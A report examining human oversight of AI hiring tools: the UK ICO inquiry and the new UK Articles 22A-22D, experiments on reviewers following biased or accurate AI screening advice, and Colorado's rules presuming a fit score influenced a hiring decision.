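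The employers explained their processes and sent documents such as privacy notices and risk assessments, and some demonstrated the software. They also sent "records of processing activities", which only describe what kinds of personal data an organisation handles and why. Despite their name, these records aren't activity logs, and the ICO doesn't list any such logs among the evidence it received.

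Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They said hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose by hand who went through to the next stage. But employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

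The ICO wrote to 16 employers, 43% of those it contacted, to explain why it thought they were making solely automated decisions. These may not be the same 16 that met by video. The 43% isn't an estimate for all UK employers, because the ICO had looked for employers likely to be automating. The ICO also cites a survey from Zinc, which sells background checks to employers. Of the 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals surveyed, 37% automated rejections entirely.

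The ICO doesn't name the employers or tools, so outsiders can't check its judgement of any of them. It also studied processes rather than outcomes, so its findings don't show how many of the people rejected for low scores were good candidates. Finding that out would take a blind reading like the one at Northmere.

Participation was voluntary, and the ICO saw largely what the employers chose to show it. This probably makes the finding about the 16 employers more convincing, since they had an incentive to present their reviewers favourably. It also makes the result for the other 21 less reassuring. The ICO says only that it saw no clear evidence of automated decisions there, and without logs it could easily have missed some.

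### When a decision counts as automated

The legal test changed just after the inquiry ended. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which worked like its EU counterpart, with Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

- **Article 22A** defines a solely automated decision and a significant one.
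- **Article 22B** restricts such decisions when they use special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.
- **Article 22C** sets out the safeguards.
- **Article 22D** lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. The ICO asks whether a competent person has enough authority and discretion to change the outcome, and can do so in practice before it takes effect. Human involvement isn't meaningful if the person applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate. The ICO considers recruitment decisions likely to be among the significant decisions the article covers.

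A recruiter who looks at an application only after the applicant complains may be providing one of the safeguards, but wasn't involved in the original decision. Some employers' managers and psychologists help configure the models that produce fit scores, but the ICO says this isn't enough human involvement in the decision, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a real applicant.

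*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel provision for law enforcement, requires anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The ICO classes fit scores as profiling, so an employer whose decisions rest mostly on a fit score should expect closer questions about what its reviewers added.

### The red, amber and green case

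The ICO illustrates the test with an employer whose tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see the rating and a copy of the candidate's answers. Training has taught the manager to review all the scores. In practice, the manager treats the three groups differently:

| Rating | What the manager does | Status of a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Looks at these candidates first | Probably a human decision, if the manager weighs up the answers |
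| Amber | Reviews some of them | The ICO doesn't say; a rejection without review would logically be automated |
| Red | Glances at them, then rejects them | Solely automated |

The red rejections count as automated, even though the manager made them by hand, because the manager didn't consider whether the red ratings were right. The manager could have read the answers and, as far as the case describes, disagreed with the rating, but having that power wasn't enough. An assessor therefore can't determine whether a decision legally counts as automated from a working override button and a written grant of authority alone.

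Both the training and the manager contributed to this failure. As the ICO describes it, the training covered reviewing the scores, so a manager who looked at every red label could claim to have followed it without reading a single answer. The training needed to cover reviewing the applications as well.

In the ICO's example of meaningful human involvement, an AI tool analyses interview answers and ranks the candidates. A recruiter reviews every candidate's scores, profile and answers to assess the tool's recommendations, with other material such as CVs available, and then decides whether each candidate progresses.

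The two employers could be using the same software. They differ in whether the person considers every candidate and whether that person reads anything besides the rating. An assessor therefore can't classify a product as "decision support" from its brochure or even a demonstration, and has to find out how each employer uses it.

The ICO doesn't say how long a person must look at an application for it to count as a review, and any fixed number of seconds would be easy to game. An assessor can instead combine records of applications being opened with seeded cases, as at Northmere. Leila's case is easier to judge because her reviewer rejected 360 people in one action based on their rank. Unless the reviewer had considered her application beforehand, her rejection was solely automated.

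One vacancy can therefore produce both kinds of decision. The ICO found that a manager might weigh up a successful candidate's answers, while another candidate in the same process was rejected with a click because of a low score. The rejected candidate has legal rights that the successful one doesn't need. An employer whose log can't distinguish the two groups would be safest giving those rights to everybody.

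### Real review or automation with safeguards

The ICO gives employers a choice. They can ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate, or accept that they are making automated decisions and apply the safeguards in Article 22C. There are four of these. The employer must:

1. tell the applicant about the decision
2. let them make representations, which means putting their side of the case
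3. let them obtain human intervention
4. let them contest the decision

Employers that didn't think they were making automated decisions hadn't set up these safeguards. According to the ICO, their privacy notices often gave only general information about the tools or referred applicants to another company's policy. In the earlier vendor audits, one vendor's policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the vendor's. But many employers already had a standard procedure for contesting recruitment decisions and getting a person to intervene, and could build on it.

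The law firm DLA Piper expects many employers to choose automation. Its *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) describes real review of every applicant as a high bar, particularly for organisations that receive many applications. The 2025 Act has also made automation easier to justify. An employer still needs a lawful basis, which is a ground in data protection law for using personal data, but it is no longer limited to the old exceptions. Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment* reports that the ICO regards legitimate interests as the most likely basis for hiring and warns against consent or contractual necessity in most cases. To rely on legitimate interests, an employer must show that its purpose is legitimate, that the processing is necessary for it, and that applicants' interests don't outweigh it.

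The second option is probably attractive because it would take less time. Northmere would need 450 hours to read all 9,000 rejected applications. About 8,800 of those applicants got past the knock-out questions. If 3% of them asked for a human review and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 88 hours.

The saving comes largely from people who never ask for a review. The blind reading at Northmere suggested that about 350 people had been wrongly rejected. If they asked at the same 3% rate as everyone else, only about ten would get a review. People who know they are well qualified may be more likely to complain, but their rate would have to be many times higher for the safeguard to catch most of the mistakes.

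*Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, the ICO's draft guide for employers, gives an example in which challenges look more effective than this. A financial services company uses software to remove graduate applicants who don't meet its minimum criteria. The software is 99.9% accurate, so among 20,000 applicants it is likely to remove about 20 suitable people. The ICO's solution is to tell candidates that the software removes only those who don't meet the criteria. Anyone rejected who meets them then knows the rejection was a mistake and can challenge it.

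This works because applicants can compare themselves with the criteria. Leila can't do the same with a rank of 212th out of 400. She doesn't know how the other applicants performed, and even from her own score she could learn little about whether the score was fair. Applicants need a useful explanation of a fit score to contest it effectively, and that explanation depends on the log.

The same draft also requires employers to correct an error quickly enough that it doesn't unfairly eliminate the candidate. A successful review comes too late if the last interview place has already gone. An assessor testing the safeguards should therefore submit a challenge from an invented applicant and record how long it takes, who handles it, and whether the person handling it can still get the applicant an interview.

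The choice also affects how accurate the software has to be, because an employer that drops human review can no longer count on recruiters to correct bad grades. It should ask the vendor for test results that would justify letting the tool decide alone. In Privacy International's test of two platforms, generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, although the AI versions lacked obvious information.

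### Why knock-out questions fall outside

Some of the employers used yes-or-no questions, known as "kill questions", to filter out people without the right to work or a required skill. The ICO doesn't treat the result as a decision, because it takes a decision to be an outcome reached "after consideration or analysis", and applying a fixed rule involves neither. An applicant rejected by such a rule has no right to human review under Article 22C, though the rest of data protection law still applies.

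There is a practical case for letting a system automatically reject applicants whom the employer can't legally hire, since a human reviewer would have to reject them too. Requiring human review of every such rejection would take up time that reviewers could spend on scored applications.

Mistakes can go unnoticed because nobody has to check whether an applicant misunderstood a badly worded question. An employer can also keep a preference outside the safeguards by turning it into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant has three years' experience.

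The ICO's documents are hard to reconcile on this point. *What is ADM?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions, states that a system can fall under the rules without using AI or a complex algorithm. The older draft on recruitment lists, among the risks of automated decision-making, software that wrongly decides someone has no right to work. In its graduate example, people whom software removed for missing the minimum criteria have a right of challenge. These positions are compatible if the software in those cases analysed something, such as a CV, while a kill question only reads the applicant's own answer. On that reading, a language model that checks a CV for a required qualification makes a decision, even if its output is only "met" or "not met".

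It is harder to tell whether the ICO's definition covers the 40 Northmere applicants with blank scores. The software never analysed their applications, and a fixed rule rejected anyone without a passing score. A literal reading of the definition could leave these applicants without safeguards because the system failed to assess them. That can't be the intention, since Northmere was using the score to decide.

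The law firm Wiggin notes in *Automated decision making* that the legislation leaves some key terms undefined and that the ICO has only proposed this meaning of "decision". An assessor should still count knock-out rejections separately and test a sample of them, so that the employer knows how many people would gain rights if the definition changed.

### The argument from efficiency

Employers told the ICO that automation shortened hiring, brought more engaged candidates to the final stages, and improved retention because the early filter found the right people. The inquiry didn't test these claims, and the last two would be hard to establish without knowing how the rejected candidates would have performed. The time saving is easier to believe, but it casts doubt on any employer's claim to review everyone, because a tool can hardly save much reading time if somebody still reads every application.

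The ICO accepts that automated hiring tools are meant to reduce human labour and so necessarily reduce human involvement. But it says that trust also requires fairness and consistency, and that human involvement can be a safeguard only if every candidate gets it, including those with low scores. It found that these aims conflict most when candidates are rejected, the stage where employers save the most time and applicants have the most to lose.

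The ICO's position is fairly generous to employers. They can keep the saving from automation, but they must stop describing the process as human review and give applicants the rights that come with automation. The ICO doesn't claim that a person would choose better than the software, and its inquiry couldn't show that.

In research for the ICO, people were generally comfortable with automation for tasks such as filtering CVs, and accepted that it could make choices fairer and more consistent. They were warier of profiling, such as online behavioural assessments. Focus group participants raised concerns about decisions made without human oversight.

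### Guidance and enforcement since March 2026

The law is in force, but the guidance on how to apply it is still in draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on its general guidance about automated decisions from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) lists inconsistent human involvement among the problems the guidance should address. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

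On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions and existing powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The recruitment guidance is further behind because the available draft was written for the old Article 22. Its consultation has closed, and the ICO has marked the draft as under review because of the 2025 Act. In one example, a company uses aptitude test scores to eliminate half of its candidates without a person considering their overall performance. Under the draft, this is unlawful unless an exception applies. The new articles allow it on most lawful bases if the company provides the safeguards and uses no special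 category data. An assessor who took criteria from the draft could therefore wrongly report a breach where the practice is now lawful.

Other parts of the draft are still useful. It treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer has no power to overturn it, even if they have read all the information. It also advises employers to record every override so they can evaluate both the system and the people reviewing its decisions.

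No enforcement action from either inquiry appears to have become public by early December 2026. All 16 employers agreed to act on the recommendations, and the ICO asked them for more information to show that they had. The ICO reserved the right to act on serious non-compliance. It hasn't published what the employers sent, so it isn't known whether any of them now review their low-scoring applicants or have told those applicants that software rejected them.

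Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* (2026), a blog post from a privacy software company, reports that EU regulators also plan to examine automated decisions in recruitment, which the European Data Protection Board has chosen for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027.

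## Experiments on people who screen applicants with AI advice

The ICO saw managers neglect low-scoring candidates but couldn't tell how many good ones they lost. Experiments can come closer to measuring that loss, because researchers control the advice and sometimes know which applicants were best. In three of the four experiments below, people chose applicants with AI advice and did not reliably correct the tool's mistakes. Some followed the advice almost exactly, while others departed from it so often that they did worse than the tool would have done alone. In the fourth, AI conducted the interviews and people made the decisions, and the results were better.

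### Racially biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. They used data from 528 participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. In each of four rounds, participants read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was a decoy whose CV suited a different job. The other four were all men, and their names and memberships of student or ethnic organisations signalled their race.

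ChatGPT wrote the work histories. Forty other people rated them, and the researchers used the four most similar ones for each job, so the main candidates were about equally qualified. Anyone who avoided the decoy had to choose either two White candidates and one non-White candidate, or one White and two non-White. The study measured how often White candidates made up the majority of those chosen.

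The first round had no AI recommendations. The other three had neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers set the moderate bias by running CVs through three real language models and copying the rate at which the models preferred White candidates. They also tested the same level of bias against White candidates. The severely biased tool recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

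| Recommendations | High-status jobs: tool favoured White candidates | High-status jobs: people did | Low-status jobs: tool favoured White candidates | Low-status jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
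| Severe, against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the tool's. When it was severe, they resisted a little, undoing between a fifth and a third of the bias as measured against their choices without AI.

The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, describes paid online participants as recruiters. The 90% is the share of rounds in which the favoured race got two of the three places, not an individual applicant's chance of an interview. In high-status jobs, when the tool severely favoured White candidates, each non-White candidate's chance fell from about 75% to 55%, and each White candidate's rose from 75% to 95%. The third place reduced the effect, because with only two places to fill, anyone who followed the tool exactly would have excluded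 both non-White candidates.

Because the candidates were equally good, participants who followed the tool didn't choose a worse one. The experiment shows that biased advice can influence how people choose between equally good candidates. It doesn't show whether people would reject a clearly better applicant on a tool's advice, which the seeded cases at Northmere tested.

Participants would also have found it very hard to detect the bias by reading carefully. Even a fair tool that had to favour one race on each list, chosen at random, would favour White candidates on all four lists one time in 16. This sort of bias shows up across hundreds of log entries, but a reviewer who sees one list at a time can easily miss it.

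The researchers excluded 345 of the 2,300 rounds because the participant chose the decoy. That makes sense in a study of racial bias, but in those rounds, 15% of the total, the participant wanted to interview an unqualified person whom the tool never recommended. They dropped another 429 rounds because of an error in the recommendations that the first participants saw.

### The test taken beforehand

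About half the participants took an implicit association test before they screened CVs, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, here race and social status. Employers already use similar tests in training on unconscious bias.

People who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and about 13 points less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-status jobs. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could reduce bias by adding such tests to hiring training.

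These results are weak support for buying a training course. The overall interaction between the order of the tasks and the status of the job was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The paper reports no significant interaction between task order and the AI's recommendations, so the test may have changed people's choices generally without making them more resistant to the tool. Participants also took the test and screened the CVs in one short session, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a week.

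Participants who called the tool's recommendations poor were also influenced by them. When the recommendations were severely biased against White candidates, these participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs about 45 percentage points less often. This analysis was exploratory, but an assessor should be cautious when a reviewer says, "I never pay attention to the score."

### Professionals who mostly ignored the tool

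The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested professionals and found a very different pattern. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. The 706 in HR made hiring decisions, and the others decided on loans.

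The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to do sums for five minutes, and used the results to train two hiring tools. The "generic" tool used gender and nationality to predict who would do well, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" tool left both out. Each HR professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, with advice from one of the tools or with none. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned money for every sum that one of their chosen applicants had got right.

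The researchers told participants which tool they had. They also warned users of the generic tool that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants barely followed either tool, and they followed the discriminatory one as often as the fair one. Even when a tool rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The results summary in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes participants as "just as likely" to follow advice from either kind of tool, which could give the impression that they relied on both. The lab's earlier post, *Fair decision making* (2024), states more clearly that they "largely ignored AI advice".

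The discriminatory "generic" tool still affected who got chosen. Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic tool, Italians did worse, and the conference paper reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), is less consistent on gender. Its summary agrees with the conference paper, but its results chapter describes less discrimination against men, with a bias against women appearing among male participants. In both accounts choices shifted towards the tool's bias, so a reviewer can disagree with a tool often and still pass on some of its bias.

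The fair tool removed the overall gender bias, but German participants still favoured Germans even though the tool ignored nationality.

HR professionals working without AI chose applicants who had done 59.1 sums on average. With either AI tool, they chose applicants who had done 59.9 on average. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the choices made without AI were no better than random and that the tools did not improve them. If the professionals had always followed the generic tool, the applicants they chose would have averaged 64.8 sums.

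The fair tool's recommended applicants averaged only 61.2, so most of the generic tool's advantage came from using gender and nationality. An employer generally can't use those lawfully, which weakens the case for letting the generic tool decide. The researchers also had no separate group of applicants to test the tools on, so both figures may be too high.

Participants' accounts of their own behaviour were of little use, because those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. In interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a tool.

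The task was artificial, since few recruiters choose staff from six facts and a prediction about mental arithmetic, and the payment rewarded arithmetic rather than fairness. But the participants were experienced professionals with money at stake, and the warning about discrimination was plainer than many vendors would write. They mostly showed what the researchers call algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, but this didn't prevent discrimination.

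### Does a better tool make reviewers careless?

An older study, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, is often cited as proof that it does. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew how well each applicant had scored. The recruiters had to judge maths ability alone, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

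He starts from a simple model in which a recruiter sees the tool's signal and works out how likely the candidate is to be good. She can follow the tool or check the application herself at a cost *C*, which in the model always gives the right answer. If a wrong decision costs 1, she should check only when her chance of being wrong exceeds *C*.

Let *C* be 0.2. If the signal makes her 70% sure that the candidate is good, following it would be wrong 30% of the time, so she checks and gets the right answer. If a more precise tool makes her 93% sure, she follows it without checking and is wrong 7% of the time. Her accuracy is perfect with a useless tool, because she checks everybody, and also with a perfect tool, but it is lower in between.

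In the experiment, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters a near-perfect tool, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told those with a tool roughly how accurate it was. The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without a tool.

| Tool | Tool was right | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters were right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | about 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
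| Good | about 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the good tool spent much less time on each application than those with the weaker one, but about as long as recruiters with no tool. It seems more likely that the weaker tool made recruiters pay more attention than that the good tool made them pay less.

The difference in accuracy is less certain. The gap between 75% and 74% correct decisions by recruiters could easily be chance (the p-value is about 0.5). The weaker tool does better only on a ten-point scale that also gives credit for confidence, where the p-value is 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis.

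Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book's claim that recruiters with the good tool did worse than those with no AI. In the results, their accuracy was slightly higher. Collins also points out that one tool was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have affected recruiters more than the tools' accuracy did. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

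His main objection is that recruiters made decisions less accurate when they used the better tool. The tool was right 85% of the time, but with a recruiter in charge the figure fell to 74%. Recruiters rejected about 26% of its recommendations although only 15% were wrong, so they overturned at least 11 correct recommendations in every 100. Recruiters with the weaker tool overturned at least 22 correct ones in every 100. In both groups, the override rate alone would have made human oversight look effective.

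Collins concludes that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He is probably right about predicting a maths score. The model's main assumption, that checking always works, clearly failed here, because recruiters without a tool were wrong 28% of the time. But most jobs have no test score that settles who should have had an interview, and a tool can predict past hiring decisions very accurately while repeating their biases. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, coded 40 works on AI in recruitment and found none that established that AI could safely make final hiring decisions.

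### AI interviewers with human decision-makers

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 real applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

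Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reproduces an abstract reporting that, contrary to professional recruiters' predictions, AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still there after 30 days by 17%.

These are relative increases, so if 100 out of every 1,000 applicants got an offer after a human interview, 112 would get one after an AI interview. The number of people who stayed rose almost as much as the number who started, so the extra recruits don't seem to have been more likely to leave, at least in the first month. This matters because more offers alone could mean that recruiters had become less strict.

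The experiment suggests that people can make good use of AI when it gives them more to read and leaves the judgement to them. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel call the AI agents "information-collection technologies", which describes their role here better than "decision-makers". However, the experiment wasn't designed to test human oversight, and nobody planted mistakes for the recruiters to find. Keeping a job for 30 days is also a low standard for a good hire.

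eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters also needed about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as notes from human ones. An employer that adopts AI interviews to save reviewers' time could therefore end up with a longer queue. Technical glitches disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews.

### Changes that might help reviewers

Employers can try several changes to the screen or the procedure. The evidence for these changes is indirect, because none of these four experiments compared reviewers with and without them.

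The Dutch regulator's guidance suggests having reviewers judge an applicant before they see the AI's score. This is the most plausible remedy when the AI's advice decides close calls. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, everyone completed a round without AI first and still followed the tool on later lists, so practising without AI on other applicants evidently isn't enough. The reviewer probably has to record a judgement on the same applicant before the score appears.

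**Showing reasons.** The Joint Research Centre's tools displayed a grade for every characteristic. In one example, one applicant got two plus signs for being male and the other got two minus signs for being female. Participants could see this discrimination, yet they followed the discriminatory tool as often as the fair one. Their reliance was already low and had little room to fall, so explanations might have more effect where people trust the tool. In their survey of earlier research, Wilson and colleagues report that explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance, depending on the type of explanation, and that one study found them more valuable in difficult tasks.

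Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people assessed candidates with a tool that favoured either German or Turkish applicants. People relied on the tool less when they noticed its bias. That is encouraging, but a moderate bias may not be visible in any single list of applicants.

**Accountability.** Dell'Acqua and the Joint Research Centre both paid participants for good choices, and the participants still did worse than the better tools. Neither experiment made anyone explain a decision to a colleague or an applicant, so the results are better evidence about bonuses than about accountability in the usual sense.

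Dell'Acqua told recruiters whether they were right on the first 12 applications, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews wanted the same kind of feedback. Recruiters rarely get it in real hiring, because they don't find out how well a rejected applicant would have done. Seeded cases are one of the few ways to provide it.

An employer can test these changes more directly than the published experiments did, and *Better Together* (2025) offers a useful design. The study advertised four real jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview. It then varied only whether the recruiter saw the AI's report on the candidate. Because the same applicants were judged with and without the report, any difference in decisions beyond chance comes from the report.

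### Can short experiments stand in for real recruitment?

The experiments had a fairly realistic pace. Wilson's participants had about a minute for each qualified CV, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent 20 to 30 seconds on each application. Northmere's reviewers kept applications open for 40 seconds on average before rejecting them.

The experiments were much shorter than real screening work. Participants saw 20 CVs, 24 applicants or 44 applications, depending on the experiment, while each of Northmere's reviewers was responsible for about 3,000 rejections in eight weeks. In the first half of the main task in Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the weaker tool spent 12 seconds longer per application than recruiters with no tool. The difference fell to 8 seconds in the second half. If extra care fades that much over 32 applications, it may not last a month.

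Wilson's exploratory analysis found no sign that people with hiring experience behaved differently from other online participants, who might follow advice because they don't care about the job. However, the analysis relied on participants' own descriptions of their experience, on a three-point scale. Among the professionals in the other two experiments, behaviour ranged from nearly ignoring the tool to following it 85% of the time. The task and the tool seem to matter at least as much as the job title, so one can't apply a figure from any of these studies to an employer's recruiters.

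All three experiments on advice also showed participants every applicant. In real recruitment, reviewers can skip applicants, as Northmere's often seemed to. The experiments leave out applicants nobody reads, so real catch rates could well be lower than those measured in the laboratory.

Scrutiny from managers can discourage overrides, as it may have at Northmere, but a recruiter who will have to work with the new employee may read more carefully than a study participant earning $8.65 for 25 minutes. Zhao and Wei argue that evidence supports claims only about what it measured, so a result about choosing between two candidates can't establish that a whole recruitment process works.

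### Using the results in an assurance review

Members of Wilson's team argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short, because people can't adequately identify and correct the bias. They don't want employers to remove people from the process, and their results don't imply that employers should. But an assessor shouldn't credit an employer with correcting mistakes just because it has a reviewer. The employer needs to measure what share of mistakes its own reviewers catch, using test cases with known mistakes planted in the system they use.

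The assessor can also measure how much showing the scores affects that rate. At Northmere, each reviewer could judge half of the test applications with scores and half without, with the halves swapped between reviewers. If reviewers caught 75% of mistakes without scores and 55% with them, the assessor would need about 90 seeded cases in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only the first test's 40 cases, split between the two versions, the assessor would probably miss it.

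The assessor needs a separate test for bias across many decisions. She can take equally strong invented CVs, change only the names and affiliations that signal race, and run them through a test copy of the tool. If the tool favoured one group on 74% of lists, as in the high-status jobs in Wilson's study, about 32 lists would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias. She can then give the same lists to reviewers, with and without the tool's recommendations, to see how much of the bias the reviewers remove.

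She should repeat the seeded test after a major update, even if the vendor shows that the new version is more accurate. Dell'Acqua's evidence that better tools lead to worse decisions is weak, but his recruiters clearly changed how long they spent and how often they followed the advice, so a catch rate from the old version may no longer hold. The announcement of the update is also worth reading, because telling reviewers that the new tool makes only "a few" mistakes might be enough to change how carefully they look.

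## Colorado and California: when an employer must show that a person decided

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will presume that a fit score influenced a hiring decision if the person deciding saw the score. To rebut this presumption, the employer needs evidence of how that person reached the decision.

Governor Jared Polis signed the underlying law on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). It replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. The state's Attorney General, who heads that department, had to write rules for applying it. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first draft to 11 August. The Attorney General adopted a revised version on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney,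 2026), a recruitment newsletter that quotes the adopted text. The rules still weren't final on 3 December. The adopted version differs from the August draft in content and numbering, so an assessor should check any criteria taken from the draft.

### Which tools the law covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The software doesn't have to use AI. The act excludes calculators, databases and tools that people use only to summarise or organise information for human review.

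A knock-out question could well fall within this definition, although it is probably outside the EU AI Act and the ICO doesn't treat its result as a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked the department to confirm that tools applying fixed cut-offs aren't covered.

Employers have duties only if the tool "materially influences" an important decision, such as hiring. The tool's output must be more than a "de minimis" (negligible) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking applicants or narrowing the choice.

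The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis". Under the first, a factor is negligible only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the second, it can be negligible if other factors played a significantly larger role. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, the second would make it easier for employers to argue that a tool falls outside the act. The department chose the second for its October draft.

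Suppose an employer gives up to 80 points for an interview and up to 20 for a fit score. One candidate gets 68 and 12, for a total of 80, and another gets 66 and 16, for a total of 82. The second candidate gets the job because of the fit score, despite a weaker interview. Under the second reading, the employer could still argue that the score was negligible because the interview carried four times the weight, but that argument would fail under the first reading.

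### The presumption and how to rebut it

Rule 6.2 of the adopted rules presumes material influence if the output is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process".

The drafts applied the presumption only if the outcome was also consistent with the output. According to Staney, the adopted rule drops this condition and instead lets an employer use a decision against the output as evidence in its favour. This makes the presumption broader, because if a manager rejects someone with a high score, the employer now has to raise the point itself.

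The adopted rules list evidence that can rebut the presumption:

- The person deciding independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had expertise in the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

The August list did not include time. Adding it gives legal weight to calculations like the one at Northmere, where reviewers had 58 seconds for each rejection.

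A manager with the time, authority and expertise to review candidates properly could still copy the system's ranking. An assessor should therefore look first for evidence that a real review happened. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, warns that it isn't enough to say that a human made the final decision.

The last item more naturally refers to the decision in dispute than to how often reviewers override the tool. If a reviewer advances one low scorer, that is little evidence of why the same reviewer rejected the next. The item mainly helps an employer that rejected someone the tool favoured. Northmere might try to use it for the 1,310 people, including Leila, whom it rejected despite scores at or above the pass mark. But Leila's reviewer rejected her because of her rank, which came from the same software, so the decision went against one of the software's outputs but followed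 another.

An employer may be able to avoid the presumption by having managers record a final decision before they see the score. The Dutch regulator recommends a similar sequence to reduce anchoring. But if managers can change their decision after seeing the score, they have arguably seen it while still deciding.

The presumption also isn't needed when software automatically rejects everyone below a pass mark and nobody sees the scores, because the software's output then determines the outcome. That counts as material influence under the act's definition.

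None of the listed evidence shows that a reviewer catches mistakes. In the seeded test at Northmere, reviewers had enough time and still missed 18 of 40 wrong scores. An employer could therefore rebut the presumption even if its reviewer had read the application carefully and wrongly rejected the applicant.

### The hiring manager who also interviews

Rule 6.3 applies the presumption to a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score, because the manager saw the score during the decision. The manager can probably rebut the presumption, but only with evidence of the review. If the manager instead consults only a ranked list and picks the top candidate, the employer has no rebuttal.

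Suppose the first manager had five finalists. An assessor would want the work samples, a record of when the manager opened them, the calendar entries for the interviews, and notes written before the decision. Notes about particular answers are much stronger evidence than "good communicator" written for all five finalists. Notes written after an applicant complained are weaker, because by then the manager knew what the notes needed to prove.

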